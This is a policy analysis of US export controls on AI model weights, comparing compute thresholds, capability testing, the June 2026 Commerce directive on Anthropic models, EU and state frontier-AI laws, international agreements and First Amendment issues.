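After training, a user can also run a reasoning model longer on a question, which takes more chip time but often gives a better answer. The rule did not count these extra operations, and it could hardly have done so, because they depend on who is using the weights. A government with a large data center might get more from a model below the threshold than a terrorist group with a few servers could get from one above it. BIS's limits on chips partly addressed this difference, but the weights control did not.

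### Which models would still have needed a license in late 2026

BIS's exemption was supposed to exempt closed models from the control once an open model surpassed them. The preamble compared the models' capabilities, but the amendments compared a closed model's training compute with the compute needed to match the best open model.

Under the amendments, an open release could exempt a closed model from the control only if matching the open model took more than 10^26 operations. This probably wouldn't have exempted any closed model by the time of the repeal, because open developers were too efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses 4 to 9 percent of them for each token, as Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3 do,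 Moonshot would have needed roughly 65 to 150 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B.

The preamble's version would have made a big difference, but estimating how big requires a score for the best open model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026, a score of 166. In Epoch's figures from earlier in the year, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and four months on average. The best open model that September should therefore have scored between 158, if it trailed by 8 points, and 161, if it trailed by four months, which is about 5 points at a rate of 14 points a year.

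The compute estimates below also rely on assumptions. The first is that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol each used about as much compute as Mythos 5 is estimated to have used, or more. The second is that Gemini 3.1 Pro used at least as much as Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7 at least as much as Claude Opus 4.5.

| Closed model | Epoch score | Assumed training operations | Controlled under the amendments? | Controlled under the preamble? |
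|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 1.3 × 10^27 or more | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 1.3 × 10^27 or more | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 1.3 × 10^27 or more | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| GPT-5.5 | 158 | Up to 1.3 × 10^27 | Yes | Doubtful |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | At least 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | At least 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 147 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

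The amendments would have kept all seven under control, including Grok 4, which by then was well behind models that anyone could download. The preamble would have kept three or perhaps four under control, each for about four months.

The compute assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten for the strongest models without changing the result much, because 1.3 × 10^27 is 13 times the threshold. The result is more sensitive to the capability scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published itself, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Officials who relied on those benchmarks might have exempted GPT-5.6 Sol as well.

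Developers have an incentive to publish comparisons that favor their models. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks in general understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. BIS wanted officials to rely on widely used benchmarks, so the preamble's exemption would probably have released closed models from the control too early.

Open models can also lag further in the capability that matters than they do on average. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. A closed model might have become exempt on its overall score two or three months before any open model could match its hacking ability.

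By late 2026, the threshold would probably have covered all the strongest closed models, which it failed to do in 2025. It would also have covered a growing number of older models not worth controlling, and the legally binding text had no working way to remove them.

### Checking a developer's figures

A weights file shows how many parameters a model has, but not how many tokens its developer trained it on. Training a model with one trillion parameters, all of which it uses for every token, takes 3 × 10^25 operations on 5 trillion tokens and 3 × 10^26 on 50 trillion, but the weights file would be the same size in both cases.

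BIS would therefore have had to rely on developers' own records, such as logs of which chips they used and for how long. By contrast, an official can look up a chip's speed on the manufacturer's data sheet and work out its TPP. Checking would have been harder still for foreign models trained on American chips. BIS claimed authority over those weights too, but might have needed a foreign government's help to see the logs.

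Outside estimates are too rough to settle a dispute. Epoch AI's *AI Models* explains that estimates labeled "confident" are accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within 10 and "speculative" ones to within 30. Epoch rates its figures for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 as likely and its figure for Grok 4 as speculative. Taken literally, those labels mean that all three models could be below 10^26. (An earlier list rated the estimate for Grok 3 as high-precision, so that model is the safest of the three.)

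Epoch sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Officials could also inspect the hardware. In early 2025, reaching 10^26 operations usually meant running tens of thousands of chips for months, which is hard to hide. Reaching the threshold has since become much easier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in two days at 40 percent of peak speed. Inspecting the hardware could show that its owner was able to train a covered model, but not which of the owner's models were covered.

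These difficulties matter most close to the threshold. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, rough records are good enough, and a large company would risk a lot by falsifying them. A developer just above 10^26 has the most incentive to understate its operations, but its model was likely to be one of the less capable ones by late 2026.

### Testing what a model can do

BIS said in the rule that it would consider better measures of capability if they became available. The obvious alternative was to test each model and control those with dangerous capabilities. Such a test might have led BIS to control Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not GPT-4.5.

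On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company needed a license to export two particular models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Naming the models avoided the problems of a compute threshold, but customers were already using them when the order came.

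A general rule would need a written standard, and which models it covered could depend on the tests it used. Epoch AI finds that GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Tests for particular dangers would be more relevant than tests of mathematics or software engineering, but they require specialist staff and access to the model, and the government may not want to publish the questions.

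A model's score can change even when the model does not. Epoch's tables give the same version of OpenAI's o4-mini a score of 144.9 in one edition and 146.9 in a later one. If the legal limit had been 146, the model would have needed a license only after the revision. The number of operations used to train a model does not change once training is finished.

Developers could also influence the results. They often prepare models for well-known benchmarks, which inflates the scores. A company hoping to avoid a license would want low scores, and might limit the model's reasoning or test it without useful tools. Officials could run the tests themselves, but only after training, when the developer had already spent the money.

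*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests combining the two approaches by using compute as an initial filter and then evaluating the models it selects. The filter would have to be lower than the one BIS chose. A filter at 10^25 operations would have selected Claude 3.7 Sonnet for testing, but including R1 would have required one near 10^24, which the paper warns could burden developers unnecessarily. Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 by mid-2025. A government laboratory could have tested that many, with far less disruption than requiring a license for each.

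## What remains of compute as a legal trigger across borders

The repeal removed the threshold of 10^26 operations from US export law, but California uses the same threshold to decide which AI developers must publish safety plans, and the European Union uses a threshold of 10^25. BIS still restricts computing power by counting chips. How much the repeal removed depends on what each law measures and what triggers it.

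### Operations, capacity and market access

ECCN 4E091 depended on the number of operations used to train a model, while the remote access rule depends on the computing power a data center supplies to certain customers. The EU and state laws also use the number of training operations to determine which models are covered, but they apply because the developer does business in the EU or the state.

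| Law | What it measures | Threshold | When it applies | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (repealed) | Operations used in training | 10^26 | Someone sends closed weights abroad | Export license |
| Remote access rule | Computing power for companies based in Group D:5 countries or Macau | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Someone supplies chips for this purpose | Export license |
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training | More than 10^25 | A developer offers the model in the EU | Risk assessment, security, incident reports |
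| California's frontier AI law | Operations used in training | More than 10^26 | A developer with a legal connection to California trains or offers the model | Published safety plan, incident reports |
| New York's frontier AI law (from January 2027) | Operations used in training | More than 10^26 | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | Published safety plan, incident reports |

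Because TPP measures speed rather than work done, comparing the two export thresholds takes some assumptions. Suppose that a customer does 16-bit arithmetic, keeps the chips running day and night at 40 percent of their peak speed, and uses all of them for a single training run. Dividing the TPP by 16 gives the peak speed in trillions of operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

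750,000 trillion × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

The AI Diffusion Rule's country allocation was 66 times as large, so the same calculation gives about two months:

| Capacity | Approximate number of H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 10.6 years | 2.3 × 10^24 |
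| 790,000,000 TPP | 50,000 | 59 days | 1.5 × 10^26 |

Both times would halve with 8-bit arithmetic.

A Chinese customer that stays just below the new limit therefore has no realistic way to train a model that ECCN 4E091 would have covered. It could still train a good model, since DeepSeek's R1 took only about 4 × 10^24 operations, which the customer could complete in five months in 16-bit arithmetic or two and a half in 8-bit. The customer could also rent from several unrelated operators, staying below the limit with each, though training one model across distant sites is slower and harder.

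The capacity limit also applies to customers that don't train models. A Chinese company that runs a small chatbot on 1,000 H100s in Osaka exceeds it, even if the chatbot took only 10^22 operations to train. But the limit would not affect a developer in Shanghai that trained a model with 10^27 operations on Chinese chips at home, or an American company that wanted to give someone a copy of a finished model.

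### The control that had no substitute

The best argument that the repeal was a loss concerns those finished copies. No other American rule used training compute to decide whether a model's weights could leave the country. The remaining general rules depend on who the recipient is. Otherwise, the government can act against one model at a time, as the Commerce Department did in its June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models.

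Commerce gave two legal grounds for that directive, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was its power under the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an EAR provision on military-intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries, which BIS can apply through an "is informed" letter. Commerce used this provision to require a license for every foreign person worldwide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters are common for chip exports but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

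The directive also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's long-standing view of cloud computing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that letting a foreigner in the United States have technology is a deemed export only if someone "releases" it, and that a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or source code.

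The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the essay points out that the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

According to the essay, direct access to the weights is probably a release. A license requirement for weights would therefore have had a firmer legal basis than the directive did.

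However, it would not have solved the problem Commerce faced in June. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations then, and Mythos 5, at an outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, was far above the threshold. But officials were reportedly worried that customers could get around the model's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Customers could do that online, and the AI Diffusion Rule deliberately did not restrict online use.

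Commerce soon dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, in a letter of 26 June quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

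Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick which criteria the department used to select these models. They also asked whether other models, including open ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce would write a general rule with public comment. A published threshold settles such questions, even if badly. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). BIS's next general regulation on AI repealed the weights control.

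### The unfinished rule on foreign training runs

The government also has no routine way to learn that a foreign company is training a large model on computers in the United States. The remote access rule does not cover chips that stay in the country, and red flag 28 is no longer in effect.

An earlier proposal would have filled much of this gap. In January 2024, the Commerce Department (2024) proposed making American cloud providers report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to send the same information to their American supplier, which would have passed it on. A provider that should have known about such a training run but failed to report it could have faced penalties.

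Commerce estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure is not very informative because it counts every telecommunications reseller in the country, and Commerce expected that most of them did not resell cloud computing.

The proposal contained no compute threshold. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately so that it could update them as the technology changed. Until it did, the default in Executive Order 14110 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data center with fast internal connections and a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. A customer using half as many chips for twice as long would have trained the same model without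 triggering a report.

Commerce never finished the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order that called for reports on training runs. The proposal's separate requirement that providers verify their foreign customers' identities rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so a later administration could revive it more easily.

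The government would have learned from a report which foreign companies were training models on American computers, though a report would not have stopped them from training the models or taking the weights back to their own countries. The government now has to get this information through intelligence work or from providers who volunteer it.

### What the European and state laws add

The repeal arguably did little harm. BIS says it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the agency's controls on chips and rented computing power remain. The EU, California and New York also have laws that use training compute to determine which models they cover, and none of these laws exempts a developer for being foreign.

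The EU AI Act has the clearest foreign reach. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable. ECCN 4E091 had no such corrections except its comparison with the best open model.

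Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law, developers promise to protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code makes an exception for models less capable than one that anyone can download. BIS described a similar exclusion in the preamble to its 2025 rule. The code compares the models' capabilities directly instead of relying on training compute, as BIS did.

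California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft or unauthorized transfer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

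The EU and California laws would cover some models that American export controls could not. If a Chinese developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Chinese chips, earned $1 billion a year, and sold access in Paris and San Francisco, the EU and California could both demand safety documents. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have applied if the developer had used no American technology. California might still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

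### Copies that never reach the market

The market laws are a poor replacement for an export control when a developer hands over weights without selling anything in the EU, California or New York. If the Chinese developer withdrew from all three and gave a copy to a Russian ministry, probably none of the three laws would apply. An American developer would find it harder to avoid these laws, because the large ones are based in California or do business there. But California would not require the developer to get permission before sending a copy to a telecom company in India. The developer would have to follow its own published security plan, which could allow the transfer.

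The EU's security duty might reach a little further. If the same American model is sold in Germany, its developer must keep the weights reasonably secure, and a badly protected copy in India could undermine that security. But the European Commission would judge the developer's security as a whole, probably after the copy had left the United States. It has no list of forbidden recipients and issues no licenses for weights.

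Unreleased models, which are often the most valuable, are another gap. The AI Act largely excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the EU market. California goes further by requiring large developers to give state officials summaries of the risks from using their most advanced models internally, but this only keeps the state informed.

The thresholds also miss some of the most important foreign models. R1 and Kimi K2.5 are below even the European threshold, which is lower than California's. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but California's definition has no equivalent provision.

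The state laws may not last, either. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California can fine a developer that ignores its law today, but Europe's lower compute threshold is more likely to last than the original American threshold of 10^26 operations.

The claim that little was lost is fairly strong for risks from models on the market, but much weaker for theft and private transfers, which were the reasons for controlling weights.

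### Whether one country can control models

Others object that the United States should not have tried to control models alone. An article in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because China's leading models moved closer to American ones during three years of tightening restrictions. It reports that Chinese open models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

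The traffic figures show that the models are popular with OpenRouter's customers, many of whom probably chose them for their price, but not that the controls helped China catch up. The DeepSeek founder's complaint about the chip embargo suggests that the gap might have closed faster without the controls.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues more narrowly that an export control works only on "something that lives in one place". In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three. The ability was therefore not unique to Anthropic, but one government could have controlled both models because both are closed and American. The better evidence is that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released strong open models at about the time of the June directive.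 The NCUSCR, an American organization that promotes relations with China, describes this timing as a tension in US strategy. Transformer's article does not claim that the Chinese models had caught up, and it grants that export controls can gain some time.

BIS intended the weights control only to delay the spread of advanced models. The United States can impose a delay of a few months without other governments' agreement, as long as the best models are American and closed. It would need their agreement to keep a dangerous capability away from everyone for years, because a French or Chinese developer could publish a model as capable as those American developers could not export.

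The obvious place to seek that agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that maintains shared lists of sensitive goods and technologies. Its lists had no entry for the weights of advanced AI models when BIS added one to the US control list, and no American ally is known to have since adopted a compute threshold for exporting weights. The Wassenaar lists do cover software specially designed to deliver or direct hacking tools, but a general-purpose model that is good at hacking is not specially designed for that purpose.

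Agreeing on a weights control through the Wassenaar Arrangement would be difficult. Decisions require consensus and Russia is a member, while China, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not. Even after members agree on an entry, each country runs its own licensing.

In 2024 several allies got around the consensus rule for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment by adopting matching controls outside the group's formal process. BIS then let exporters send these items without a license to countries with equivalent controls. BIS could have controlled model weights the same way, but in January 2025 it instead claimed authority over foreign models trained on American chips. This covered more countries immediately but gave their governments no part in writing the rules.

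### Treaties and talks

Some proposed international agreements go beyond exports and limit training itself. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of runs above 10^22, and place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under supervision. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed capping training at 10^27 operations and limiting how fast a system may run.

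These numbers reflect different views of where the danger begins. MIRI's cap would have prohibited R1, while Aguirre's would have allowed every model whose training compute was publicly known in 2025. The outside estimate of Mythos 5's training compute is above both caps.

The drafts measure capacity as well as operations because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can reconstruct a training run. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a country that declared all its larger clusters could hardly break MIRI's limit in secret. The American capacity limit of 12,000,000 TPP would be far too loose for this purpose, because a customer just below it could perform 10^24 operations in 39 days.

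A treaty would also have to deal with existing models, because a cap on new training does not stop anyone from copying weights. Any country could run or fine-tune an open model it had downloaded before signing.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but are far from such an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither government announced a limit on training compute or a control on weights.

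The argument for international agreement is sound for any goal more ambitious than delay, but no such agreement exists. Repealing the American control did not obviously bring one closer, and the Trump administration did not ask China or US allies for anything in return.

### Proposals for a new control

BIS could restore a control on weights without bringing back the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown suggested in June 2026 that, once the government identified the technical features that worried it, BIS could publish a control with clear thresholds in a temporary category called 0Y521. This category lets BIS restrict a new technology while it decides on a permanent entry. BIS used it in January 2020 for certain software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images. The thresholds for weights could be based on compute, test results or both.

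Other recent proposals concern open models, which the 2025 control left out. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that the administration's voluntary safety review of new models should also cover open ones, which it apparently excludes. The exclusion seems to have followed a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. Khawam is more cautious about using export controls for open models. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so a restriction has to take effect before publication.

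Restricting speech before publication may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A group led by Mozilla and the civil liberties organization CDT (2024) warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights interfere with scientific debate.

The warning relies on a dispute from the 1990s, when the State Department refused an export license to Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court ruled that the program's source code was protected speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, and the government settled before a new ruling. The opinion has no legal force, but other appeals courts reached similar conclusions about source code in 2000 and 2001.

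*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that model weights look much less like speech than source code does. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers and understand what a model does. The weights' main purpose is to make a machine operate. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as a developer who publishes weights mainly to protest against regulation, or a restriction that prevents people from using models at all.

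This seems right about most weights, but courts have not settled the question. Researchers do study and share weights to learn how models work, which is closer to Bernstein's situation than a bank running a chatbot is. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

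The problem is much smaller for closed weights. A developer that sends a customer a confidential copy is not telling the public anything, so a new version of ECCN 4E091 that again exempted published models would be fairly easy to defend. But it would not cover the models that adversaries can get most easily.

A system that required permission to publish would need more safeguards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also doubt that weights are protected speech, but they think a licensing system with suitable procedures could survive even if weights are protected. They expect Congress would have to pass a law first, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim major new powers under old statutes. Controlling the publication of AI research would be harder still, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

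The usual standard for licensing speech comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. It requires officials to decide quickly, the government to go to court if it wants to block publication, and the court to rule promptly. Under export licensing, by contrast, the developer has to ask for permission, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. If BIS used its existing process to license open models, it would repeat much of what the appeals court objected to in Bernstein's case.
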